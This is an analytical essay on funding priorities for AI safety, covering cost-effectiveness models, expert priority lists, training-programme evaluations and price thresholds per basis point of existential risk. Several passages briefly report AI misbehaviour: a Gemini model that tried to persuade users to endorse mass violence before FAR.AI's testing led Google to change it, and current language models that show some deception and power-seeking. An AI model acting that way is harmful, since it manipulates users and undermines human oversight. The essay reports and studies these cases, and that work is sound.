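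Dickens is least certain about how bad the bad outcome would be. A future that spread wild animal suffering across the universe might be 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. General alignment work would then harm animals on average, because 70% × 1 − 30% × 100 = −29.3. If his other inputs stay the same, the work becomes harmful on average once the bad outcome is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. This follows his model in assuming that a misaligned AI would be neither good nor bad for animals, and that assumption may also be wrong.

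He concludes that campaigning for a pause in AI development is better than working on alignment for animals. He already thought that such campaigns were better than extra alignment research and, judging by the model, work on alignment for animals is not dramatically better than alignment research. But his conclusion follows only if campaigning beats alignment research by a larger factor than the animal work does, which the model cannot show because it contains no estimate for campaigning.

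### Choosing what many views support

Dickens accepts strong assumptions in exchange for strong recommendations. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), tries to rely on them less. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looks for interventions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives. From these, he picks the ones that are most neglected relative to their possible benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He arrives at eleven priorities:

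1. Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI.
2. Reveal what AI can already do, through third-party testing and by tracking computing power.
3. Agree on red lines and emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Prepare for an international slowdown.
5. Keep a balance of power between companies and countries.
6. Protect AI models from theft.
7. Reduce the danger from engineered pandemics.
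8. Prepare for later questions, such as digital minds and the governance of space.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this work.
10. Make more people aware of the risks and train them to help.
11. Improve the list.

Todd puts alignment research first and includes work on digital minds. Dickens left out both. Todd thinks early work on digital minds could set precedents even if AI progress is fast, which is a reasonable answer to Dickens's claim that such work is either unnecessary or too late.

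Some of the priorities do not clearly pass Todd's own test. He suggests that countries such as the United Kingdom or Japan might build a leading AI company as a check on American power, but someone worried about a race would see that company as another competitor. Raising awareness can also backfire. Dickens argues that talk of AI's importance has encouraged people to start AI companies and race against China, and that advocates should stress the danger instead. Todd acknowledges that every intervention "could easily make things worse".

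### Testing the rule on a pause and on third-party testing

People disagree sharply about an international pause. Dickens believes a moratorium on the most advanced AI would be the best outcome, although none of his top projects depends on it. The potential harms he takes most seriously are that a pause would delay medical advances and leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that AI might help prevent. He replies that a delay of a few decades matters far less than extinction if future generations count about as much as present ones. He also notes that most people who study existential risk put the risk from AI 10 to 100 times higher than all other existential risks combined. But a pause could still do harm if only the more careful developers obeyed it.

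The following made-up scores show how Todd's rule handles such a case. Suppose a funder thinks three views are equally likely to be correct.

| View | Value of a pause | Value of third-party testing |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI is likely | +100 | +6 |
| Advanced AI will be safe and very beneficial | −20 | 0 |
| A rival country will cheat | −40 | +3 |
| Average | +13 | +3 |

The pause fails Todd's test because it is harmful on two of the views, but its expected value is more than four times that of testing. Avoiding contested options can therefore mean giving up a lot of expected good. But if a rival's cheating would do 100 units of harm instead of 40, the pause's expected value falls to −7. Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately enough to rule that out, which is the main argument for Todd's rule.

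Todd himself proposes preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. Experts would work out how to verify compliance and build links between Chinese and Western researchers. If governments could then pause only when the first view was correct, the option would be worth 33 units (a third of 100), before subtracting the cost of preparing. This assumes that governments would find out in time whether that view was correct, and would use the power well. Someone who expected governments to pause too readily would not regard the preparation as neutral.

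Preparing for a possible slowdown in AI development already has wide support. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement across the field" in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the signatories agreed only on having the option to slow down. A separate proposal that month, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), went further and called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" lasting perhaps a decade. Asking for less attracts more support, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much the tools would reduce risk.

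Third-party testing meets that standard more easily. Todd worries that a company could secretly use AI to speed up its research, and wants an outside body to test the latest models and publish the results. American, British and European officials already support some kind of testing. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), an American executive order in June 2026 directed the government to test leading models for hacking ability before release. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers in August.

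This support does not ensure that the tests are good. Founders Pledge warns that weak testing gives only the appearance of safety. The same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody has recorded the conditions. Official teams are also small. Dickens adds that voluntary standards are easy to abandon and that nobody yet knows how to write one that would prevent extinction.

Testing can still change how companies behave. The research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade users to endorse it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in this example because it has since funded FAR.AI's testing work, but the result is much more specific than a general endorsement of testing.

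Broad agreement is thus better evidence that an intervention is safe to try than that it will do much good. As with the expert surveys, the agreement may also come from a narrow group, since Todd looks for it among the people he most respects. Popular ideas also tend to be less neglected. However, a policy with support from several camps is more likely to survive a change of government, which is why Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* favours "politically resilient advocacy". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a January 2026 meeting where American politicians and experts similarly looked for "no-regrets" actions.

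### Founders Pledge's guide

Founders Pledge published a guide for donors in 2024, two years before Todd's list. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* picks four focus areas and recommends one organisation for each:

| Focus area | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Resilience to AI disasters | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI |
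| Coordination between major players | Effective Institutions Project |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI |

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* bases the case for the resilience area on three layers of defence: preventing anyone from deploying dangerous AI, stopping a local disaster from becoming global, and stopping a global disaster from becoming existential. Suppose the layers fail 10%, 50% and 50% of the time. The overall risk is then 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, and halving any one of the failure rates halves that risk. A donor should therefore look for the layer that is cheapest to improve. Founders Pledge thinks most money goes to prevention. However, an AI system that can defeat the first layer may also be good at defeating the others, which would make extra layers less useful than this calculation implies.

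Founders Pledge chose the organisations by looking for important gaps that a capable team could fill with more money. Its review *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* recommends the institute because lawmakers need help writing rules that will stand up in court, people the institute trained have moved into influential jobs, and it had specific hiring plans. The review *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* emphasises that group's links with large mainstream donors, whom no other organisation seemed to be bringing together. The review *FAR AI* cites that organisation's influence on research at major AI companies and its dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists. These reasons are plausible, but the reviews give no estimates of cost-effectiveness, so a donor cannot tell how much better one recommendation is than another.

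The guide's best-known figure is that the world spent $250 on making AI more capable for every $1 spent on making it safe. Its author, Tom Barnes, explains the calculation in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*. In 2023 companies spent about $25 billion on building generative AI, while philanthropists spent about $100 million on safety. The $100 million leaves out safety work by governments and AI companies. Barnes guessed that the ratio within leading companies was perhaps 100 to 1. Some work is also hard to classify, such as training models on human feedback, which makes them both safer and more useful.

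The ratio suggests that safety was neglected in 2023, but it does not show which kind of safety work was most neglected or how much good another dollar would do. It is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving's expected spending for 2026 is about ten times that $100 million.

### Research or advocacy

Supporters of technical research can argue that advocacy only buys time for it. Dickens wants a moratorium to last until people know how to make advanced AI safe, and someone still has to work that out. Laws also need a standard to enforce, and he admits that nobody can yet write one that would prevent extinction. Todd thinks the research is urgent because companies will use the next generation of AI systems to build and align the one after. He says the number of concrete projects is growing and the main shortage is increasingly in engineering and operations.

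On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Barnes says that AI companies concentrate on methods with commercial uses and neglect more theoretical work on systems far more capable than people. Small outside groups can contribute to that work without huge amounts of computing power. Research is also less likely than a campaign to create political enemies, although it can do harm in other ways, such as by making AI more capable.

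Advocates reply that research reduces risk only if companies or governments use it, and that competition discourages them from using it. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questioned part of this argument in a comment on the announcement of the Founders Pledge guide. He argued that fully informed developers might have no reason to race, because a company that caused human extinction would also destroy itself. If the real problem is that nobody can predict AI's effects, further investigation may help more than regulation.

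Barnes answers that the heads of AI companies already say the danger is real, but continue because they expect someone else to build the technology if they don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, although all would do better if they all held back. A rule that binds everyone can solve it, while better information does not. The July statement supports Barnes. Its signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

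The argument from neglectedness has also grown stronger since Dickens made it. In 2025 FAR.AI alone secured over $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and Coefficient Giving's technical budget has since roughly tripled. But advocacy may also be becoming less neglected, now that senior staff at AI companies are asking for government action.

The most serious worry about advocacy is that it provokes opposition. In response, Dickens cites research finding that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He reasons that if protests don't backfire, milder advocacy probably doesn't either, but admits he has no direct evidence. The best studies measure how large national protests affect public opinion or votes, not whether lobbying for AI rules leads companies to lobby harder against them or makes the issue partisan. Dickens also says that some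 people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

The risk of backlash may have to be very high to justify funding research over advocacy when advocacy has much less money. Suppose advocacy gets a tenth as much money as research, and doubling either budget would achieve the same amount. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar then does ten times as much good in advocacy as in research, before counting any harm. Research catches up only if the expected harm from advocacy cancels nine-tenths of its expected benefit, for example if advocacy has a 50% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal damage.

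But if doubling the advocacy budget would achieve only a fifth as much, a dollar of advocacy is just twice as good before counting the risk of harm. A 25% chance that advocacy does as much harm as it would otherwise do good is then enough to make the two options tie. Dickens has some evidence that advocacy is neglected, but very little on how much a doubling would achieve. He is hopeful partly because a strict AI safety bill in California, SB 1047, failed only when the governor vetoed it, and a weaker one has since become law. Both were state bills, however, and he considers the weaker one far from sufficient to prevent extinction.

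## The Center for AI Safety: measuring training programmes in research years

Dickens had little evidence on what doubling the advocacy budget would achieve. Funders of training programmes have a similar problem, because nobody can observe how much the graduates reduce the risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research on AI risk and runs courses and events for researchers, commissioned models that instead estimate how much useful safety research a programme adds per dollar. The models were published in July 2023.

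### The quality-adjusted research year

The models count in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems reliable when someone feeds them inputs designed to fool them. Three weights convert other work into this unit, and each is a rate of exchange between hours:

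- Researcher type: how many hours of a research scientist's work are worth one hour of this person's, if all else is equal. A professor's hour counts as 10, and an engineer's or PhD student's as 0.1.
- Ability: how many hours from a researcher of average ability are worth one hour from this researcher.
- Relevance: how many hours of research on adversarial robustness are worth one hour on this topic. Research on trojans (hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model) counts as 10, and research on stopping AI systems from seeking power counts as 100.

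An hour of a professor's work on power-seeking therefore counts as much as 10,000 hours of an equally able engineer's work on adversarial robustness.

The modellers add up each participant's research over 60 years. They reduce the total for less productive years, for the chance that the person leaves AI, and for research that happens later. They do this once assuming that the programme runs and once assuming that it doesn't:

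Cost-effectiveness = (expected research years with the programme − expected research years without it) ÷ cost in millions of dollars

The simplest case is a $500,000 grant that pays a scientist to research trojans for a year instead of something irrelevant. The modellers assume the scientist has ten times the average ability, so the year is worth 1 × 10 × 10, or 100 research years. Small deductions for time and productivity reduce this to 84. Dividing by the grant's $0.5 million gives about 170 research years per $1 million.

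Measuring the effect of a social event in research years takes more steps. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses the example of a $5,200 get-together on AI safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

1. About 310 people attend. Many are professors, so together they count as 680 research scientists.
2. The average relevance of their research rises from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of about 0.051.
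3. Over 60 years, that adds 680 × 0.051 × 60, or about 2,100 research years.
4. The deductions for later research, lower productivity and leaving AI divide this by 14, which leaves 150.
5. Dividing 150 by 0.0052 gives about 29,000 research years per $1 million.

The companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), applies the same method to student programmes. The combined results are as follows.

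| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power-seeking (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS workshop with smaller awards (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
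| Stipends for undergraduate researchers | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year's funding for a scientist (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Five years' funding for a PhD student (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

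### Why the cheapest event comes first

The best result is about 6,000 times the worst, mostly because the programmes' costs per person differ so much. The social costs about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. The model's figures imply roughly $80,000 for each Atlas participant. The workshop adds more than twice as much research as the social but costs 21 times as much, largely because of $100,000 in awards.

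The result also depends on an assumption about how the social affects attendees' work. A gain of 0.051 in average relevance is equivalent to about one attendee in 200 switching permanently from irrelevant work to a topic with a weight of 10, which is fewer than two of the 310 attendees. A good conversation at the social might cause such a switch, but the event might equally change nobody's work, and the organisers would struggle to tell the difference. They counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as an attendee.

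The social's first place therefore depends largely on a tiny cost and a guessed effect. But even if the true effect were only a hundredth of the assumed one, the social would produce 290 research years per $1 million, more than funding the scientist directly. So cheap events are probably worth holding if someone is already willing to organise them.

The figure is much less useful for deciding how to spend $1 million, because that would pay for about 190 such socials and there are not 190 conferences like NeurIPS. The modellers acknowledge that socials are harder to expand than workshops or prizes, and that a funder with a large budget should probably run several kinds of programme. The result is also fragile for a single social, because about half of the budget goes on fixed costs and a rise in wages could leave nothing to spend on attendees.

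### Doubts about the inputs

One reader of the code was surprised that a single social event would raise the relevance of people's research by 25%, or add half a research year per attendee. The reader also noticed that the modellers had divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although their other inputs implied about 312. The mismatch may be a mistake, but it does not explain the high estimate, because using the same number in both places would raise the estimate by about 28%.

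Another reader asked how the modellers knew how many people changed topic. The modellers replied that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied the Center's own relevance weights. They called the process far from perfect and wanted future studies to survey the participants themselves. They also argued that these guesses hardly affect the ranking of the professional programmes. The assumed effects differ between programmes by a factor of about two, while costs per participant differ by a factor of about 20 and the average weight for researcher type by a factor of about seven.

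The reader was not persuaded, and the objection is good. If a workshop converted 100 times as many people as a social, the ranking would change, and nobody has measured whether it does. In their defence, the modellers assume that the effects are similar, but that is part of what a funder would want to find out.

A third reader could not find the scientist's tenfold ability factor in the published code, where every ability setting seemed to be one. The published result of 84 research years includes the factor, so this may only be a gap in the documentation. Without the factor, funding the scientist would yield about 17 research years per $1 million instead of 170.

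The relevance weights have an even larger effect. The modellers accept that switching between two plausible sets of weights could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of more than 1,000. The hypothetical prize does so well mainly because the Center considers research on power-seeking ten times as relevant as research on trojans. A funder who disagreed would rank the programmes differently, even using the same attendance records.

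Atlas came last, but the models count only technical safety research, and Atlas was mainly a programme in clear reasoning with some AI safety content. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers tried to err on the optimistic side where they were very unsure.

### The discount on later research

The modellers treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it lies in the future. Their main reason is that new research topics often grow exponentially at first. Someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. The modellers suggest that the field studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks might now be 20% larger if it had started a year earlier. They also consider a 30% discount plausible, especially for people who expect advanced AI soon.

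Others think that later work would be worth more because the most valuable safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts. The modellers reply that today's language models already show some deception and power-seeking, so much of what researchers learn from them should carry over to later models. However, the modellers' own example also gives some support to the opposing view. Several leading teams have since scaled back the attempt to explain neural networks fully, which suggests that people who start later may at least know better which topics to choose.

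A third-year undergraduate takes roughly eight years to finish a PhD. With a 20% annual discount, a research year eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of one today. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, that future research year is worth 1.2⁸, or 4.3, of today's. Relative to work done now, the student's future research is about 26 times as valuable under the second assumption as under the first.

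The choice between students and professionals can therefore depend on the discount rate. At the default rate, every professional programme beats every student programme, although the Trojan Detection Challenge is barely ahead of the undergraduate stipends. The stipends come out best at very low rates, including those at which later research is worth more. Higher rates particularly reduce Atlas's estimated value because its participants are the youngest. They favour the student group, which includes PhD students who will produce research sooner.

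A steady percentage also represents a deadline poorly. If transformative AI arrives within five years, as Dickens thinks it may, and research after that point is too late to help, most of what a high-school student might eventually contribute is worth little, however fast the field grows.

### What the unit leaves out

Work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders is scored at zero in these models. If a course led one participant to draft a good AI law and another to spend a year on adversarial robustness, only the second would add to the course's score. The models also include no method for valuing someone who manages a research organisation or campaigns for safety rules.

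These omissions may steer money towards people who are already easier to find. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most training programmes select and produce researchers, leaving a much smaller pool for advocacy and running organisations. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, there are many young technical researchers but too few senior people to mentor them. Adding up research years hides this shortage, because another junior researcher raises the total even if nobody has time to supervise them.

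The unit also does not measure harm. Irrelevant research gets a weight of zero, so a course whose graduates went on to speed up dangerous AI development would look useless rather than harmful. The effect of a research year on the risk of catastrophe is also unknown. The modellers avoided converting research years into risk reduction because doing so would need strong assumptions. SoGive's work on the price of risk reduction is relevant to that conversion. The modellers suggested that a funder could at least set a fixed exchange rate between research years and other goals, and apply it consistently.

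### Evaluations since 2023

The Center has shown little public sign of updating the models. A copy of their code, the Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, records only three sets of changes, although this is weak evidence because the Center could have continued the work privately. Other people have used the unit. An assessment of AI Safety Camp, which introduces newcomers to safety research, estimated that the camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Using the higher cost and assuming ten research years from each person, the assessment calculated 333 research years per $1 million.

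Someone pointed out in a reply that, discounted at 20% a year, even an endless career is worth only five research years today, and that engineers count for a tenth as much as scientists. The author cut the estimate to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before participants entered the field would halve that figure.

Spending has grown much faster than the evidence. A member of Coefficient Giving's team for this kind of work writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She thinks the work is underrated but has no rigorous way to compare it with direct research or policy work. Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter named a university group among their four biggest career influences, while 2% named Atlas. This fits the models' results, which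 favour student groups, but Atlas was a single programme and there were many university groups. The survey also left out people whom the programmes had failed to influence.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, so the models' estimates of what participants would have done without the programme are still mostly guesswork.

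According to Thomas-Walters, a programme adds to the field only if its graduate would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. The research-year formula leaves out the second condition. It compares each participant's career with and without the programme, so it counts a graduate's research years even if the graduate displaced another capable applicant.

Her proposed study would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Programmes already score their applicants, and researchers could check public records to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to give a clear result alone, so she suggests pooling their data. MATS, a large research fellowship, had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 group. But its mentors choose from separate ranked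 lists, so there is no single cut-off score for the final decision.

Some organisers doubt that such a study would measure what matters most. A contributor from ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants near the cut-off would reveal little about those three. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and the study would mainly help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, not whether a programme should exist.

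Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says the programme aims to speed up careers as well as create new ones, and that picking fellows at random would waste scarce mentors' time. This is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but the near-miss study would use decisions that programmes have already made. Kidd also says Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail but has not published the results, so the funder may know more than outsiders can check.

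Most of the evidence MATS has published comes from its alumni. MATS analysed a 2025 survey with 123 respondents and treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. In its summary, MATS concludes that contacts and credentials matter more than skills, but in its own counts 32 people credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good plans to include a comparison group for its next course.

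## SoGive: what a basis point of risk reduction should cost

In November 2021, Rethink Priorities researcher Linch Zhang asked on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, how much the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The answers ranged from $25 million to at least $70 billion.

A funder with an agreed price per basis point could compare projects in unrelated fields. Suppose a vaccine project costs $60 million and would reduce risk by half a basis point, while a laboratory that tests AI models costs $9 million and would reduce it by a tenth of a basis point. The vaccine project costs $120 million per basis point and the laboratory $90 million. At a price of $100 million per basis point, the funder would pay for the laboratory but not the vaccine project, without having to decide whether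 AI is a more urgent problem than pandemics.

An agreed price also shows when a problem is too small to justify much spending. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that asteroids carry about a one-in-a-million risk of existential catastrophe this century, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating that risk would be worth only $1 million. Eliminating the risk from climate change, which he puts at about one in a thousand, could justify spending up to $1 billion.

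People answered Zhang's question in very different ways:

| How the respondent reached a figure | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Asked how much of the movement's money they would be sorry to lose in exchange for one basis point | $25 million to $50 million |
| Assumed that a longtermist fund does 10 to 100 times as much good as leading health charities, and worked backwards | $34 million to $340 million |
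| Guessed how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | $154 million |
| Looked at the grants that funders were only just willing to make (Zhang's own answer) | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Multiplied 700,000 present lives by $5,000 each | $3.5 billion |
| Included later years, with a discount of 5% a year | At least $70 billion |

The person who gave the lowest answer first thought they would feel comfortable defending a price of $50 million per basis point for well-chosen projects. They then imagined taking $100 million from existing organisations to buy a single basis point, disliked the idea, and halved their answer to $25 million.

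Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a fund that would give $30,000 to $10 million in seed money to projects that could, if all went well, remove at least one basis point of risk for $100 million to $1 billion. As of September 2022, Zhang had no plans to launch it. He also worried that people would base large decisions on his "relatively off-the-cuff" figures, or repeat them until they looked better supported than they were.

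SoGive, the British charity evaluator, took the median of the forum answers, about $1 billion (£750 million), as its tentative standard. One reader of SoGive's *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* asked why SoGive had preferred that figure to one based on its existing standard for saving a life. SoGive later commissioned a more careful report from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who published it on the EA Forum in July 2026, some years after writing it, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. He added that he no longer had the innocence to think such work worth the effort, given how funders behave.

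### Ten ways to set a threshold

Sempere considers ten ways to judge whether a project that reduces existential risk is good enough to fund.

| Method | What a funder would do | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Fund projects at random and compare the results | No |
| Shapley values | Divide the credit for a result among everyone who contributed | No |
| Natural experiments | Compare people just above and just below a programme's cut-off | No |
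| Direct estimates | Estimate how much risk each project removes | Maybe |
| Relative values | Ask people how much better one project is than another | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Count papers, insights or policy meetings, adjusted for quality | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Look for prices at which the decision is obvious | Yes |
| Other funders | Use another fund's grants as the standard | Not really |
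| Expert intuition | Rely on an experienced grantmaker | In moderation |
| Scoring rubrics | Award points on a checklist and add them up | No |

There is no second world to use as a control group, so a trial could only test an earlier step, such as whether campaigns get laws passed. Even then, there are usually too few similar projects to compare.

Even with a perfect trial, a funder could count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a law passes only if one group drafts it and another lobbies for it. Each group could claim the whole benefit, and a funder who added up the claims would count it twice. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors might have joined, which here gives each group half the credit. But to calculate them, the funder would have to know what every combination of contributors would have achieved. As a rough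 substitute, Sempere suggests lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a result requires.

Scoring rubrics are easy to use, but their totals, like the promise scores in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, are not proportional to value. The checklist may also give too little weight to whatever matters most.

Sempere first planned to use another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, as the standard, which seems simpler. But the fund spent only about an hour on each grant, and he thought the value of its grants varied widely from year to year. If funders watch one another, each may also wait for the other to pay for a project they both like, or take the other's refusal as evidence of a problem it has not heard about.

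It is more practical to count intermediate outputs, as the Center for AI Safety did with research years, but someone still has to decide how many good papers are worth one change in policy. A few price limits can help a funder accept the best projects and reject the worst without a full analysis, but they can't settle that question either.

### Three prices

Sempere proposes three such limits, which it is convenient to call the ambitious price, the research benchmark and the upper limit.

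| | Ambitious price | Research benchmark | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | All the money ÷ all the risk | Cost of AI safety work so far ÷ risk it has removed | Cost of a worldwide emergency effort ÷ all the risk |
| Median per basis point | $4.2 million | $26.7 million | $3.2 billion |
| Mean per basis point | $5.4 million | $94 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Range | $1.5 million to $13 million | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $400 million to $23 billion |
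| Decision | Fund anything cheaper with enthusiasm | Fund anything cheaper; otherwise, consider funding research instead | Reject anything dearer |

The ambitious price assumes that it would be good if everyone trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and the risk fell to zero. Sempere estimated that they have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. For example, $7 billion divided by 1,600 basis points (16%) is about $4.4 million per basis point. His simulation draws from the full ranges and gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point.

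He calls this a minimum willingness to pay, with good reason. Suppose funders buy the cheapest reductions first until their money runs out. They cannot remove more than all the risk, so the average price they pay per basis point is at least the total money divided by the total risk. Because they buy the cheapest first, the last project they fund costs at least that average. A funder that refuses to pay even the ambitious price is therefore too strict, unless its money has a better use elsewhere.

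The research benchmark is what a donor could get by paying for technical AI safety research instead. Sempere chose it because such research can absorb more money and seems unlikely to increase the risk. He found it easier to picture the effect of the whole field than that of one researcher, so he used these estimates:

- The field has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points (1 to 200 basis points).
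- It has 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each person costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in the field for three to seven years on average.

The research benchmark would matter most in practice, because most of the prices people gave Zhang fall between it and the upper limit. It can also be used to judge the grants in the Center for AI Safety's models. At 170 research years per $1 million, $26.7 million spent on individual scientists would buy about 4,500 research years. Those grants would match the benchmark only if that much research were enough to remove a basis point of risk.

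SoGive doubted some of the inputs. In a note in the report, it suggested that the field might have removed more risk than assumed, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would lower the cost per basis point, but also that each person might cost more. The benchmark also measures the average result of past work, so if returns diminish, the next researcher will achieve less than the average one did. Sempere partly answers this by pointing to MATS, a research fellowship whose selection and mentoring probably make it at least as cost-effective as the field as a whole.

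To set the upper limit, he imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges gives a total cost of about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He thinks humanity could not organise anything larger against a threat as ambiguous as AI. A method that costs more than this per basis point could not solve the problem even if the whole world adopted it.

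Sempere acknowledges that a limit on what humanity can spend does not strictly apply to one donor. A donor with $10 million might find that the best option left is a small, expensive project that can't be repeated. Sempere treats a price above the limit as a warning of gross inefficiency, which is reasonable for a first check. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption about AI spending is equivalent to $10 billion per basis point, which is about three times the median limit but within the range.

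### Why the research benchmark has such a strange mean

The mean of the research benchmark is about 3,500 times its median. This happens because the calculation divides by the amount of risk removed, which may be close to zero. Suppose the field has cost $800 million, and three results are equally likely:

| Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 100 basis points | $8 million |
| 30 basis points | $27 million |
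| 0.01 basis points | $80 billion |

The median cost is $27 million, but the mean is almost $27 billion, nearly all of it from the case where the field achieved almost nothing. A slightly smaller number in the last row would raise the mean by billions but would hardly change anyone's view of the field. The published mean of $94 billion is similarly unstable and should not guide any decision.

Someone who maximises expected value should average the risk removed per dollar instead. In the example, the expected reduction is about 43 basis points for $800 million, or $18 million per basis point. Sempere also publishes this kind of average. His model gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The mean makes research look much better than the median does because it includes the chance that the field has been very successful. An expected-value maximiser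 should therefore require a competing project to beat $7.4 million, not $26.7 million. A donor who distrusts the optimistic end of the estimates might prefer the median.

### What a result is worth and what to pay for it

In 2021 Sempere gave the highest answer to Zhang's question, at least $70 billion. He soon described it as an upper bound that makes no practical difference, because a basis point is probably available for much less. In a later report, he illustrated the difference between what something is worth and what one should pay for it with headphones. He estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity. He would pay $6,000 if he had to, but excellent ones cost under $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake.

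The same distinction explains much of the disagreement over basis points. With 8 billion people alive, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves an expected 800,000 lives. Three reasonable questions have very different answers even without counting future generations, whose value could raise the first two figures enormously.

| Question | Calculation | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
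| What is the reduction worth to the people it protects? | 800,000 lives × $10 million | $8 trillion |
| When does it match the best health charities? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| What might a donor pay for it today? | Median of the research benchmark | $27 million |

The $10 million is the official American value of a life, which Jones also used. A donor choosing between malaria nets and AI safety should use the $4 billion figure, or a higher one if future people count. But a donor who has already chosen existential risk should look for the cheapest reduction. A donor who spends $1 billion on one basis point because that is less than $4 billion, when basis points were available for $27 million each, could have bought about 37 for the same money.

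Sempere suspects that confusion between these questions has made longtermist projects look better than they are. Such confusion arises easily. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, mentioned in an interview a value of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. This puzzled Zhang, because the funder's grants suggested that it would pay far less. But the figure was a deliberately conservative estimate for research on faster responses to new pathogens, and the funder wanted it to compare longtermist work with global health. Someone can believe that spending $20 billion per basis point is better than spending the money on global health and still refuse to pay that much.

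A funder may still have good reason to pay more than the lowest price per basis point. The best projects may be unable to use more money, and money may not be the scarcest resource. For example, a funder with plenty of money and few staff may sensibly choose a project at $40 million per basis point that needs only money over one at $20 million that needs months of a rare expert's time.

### What more money does to the price

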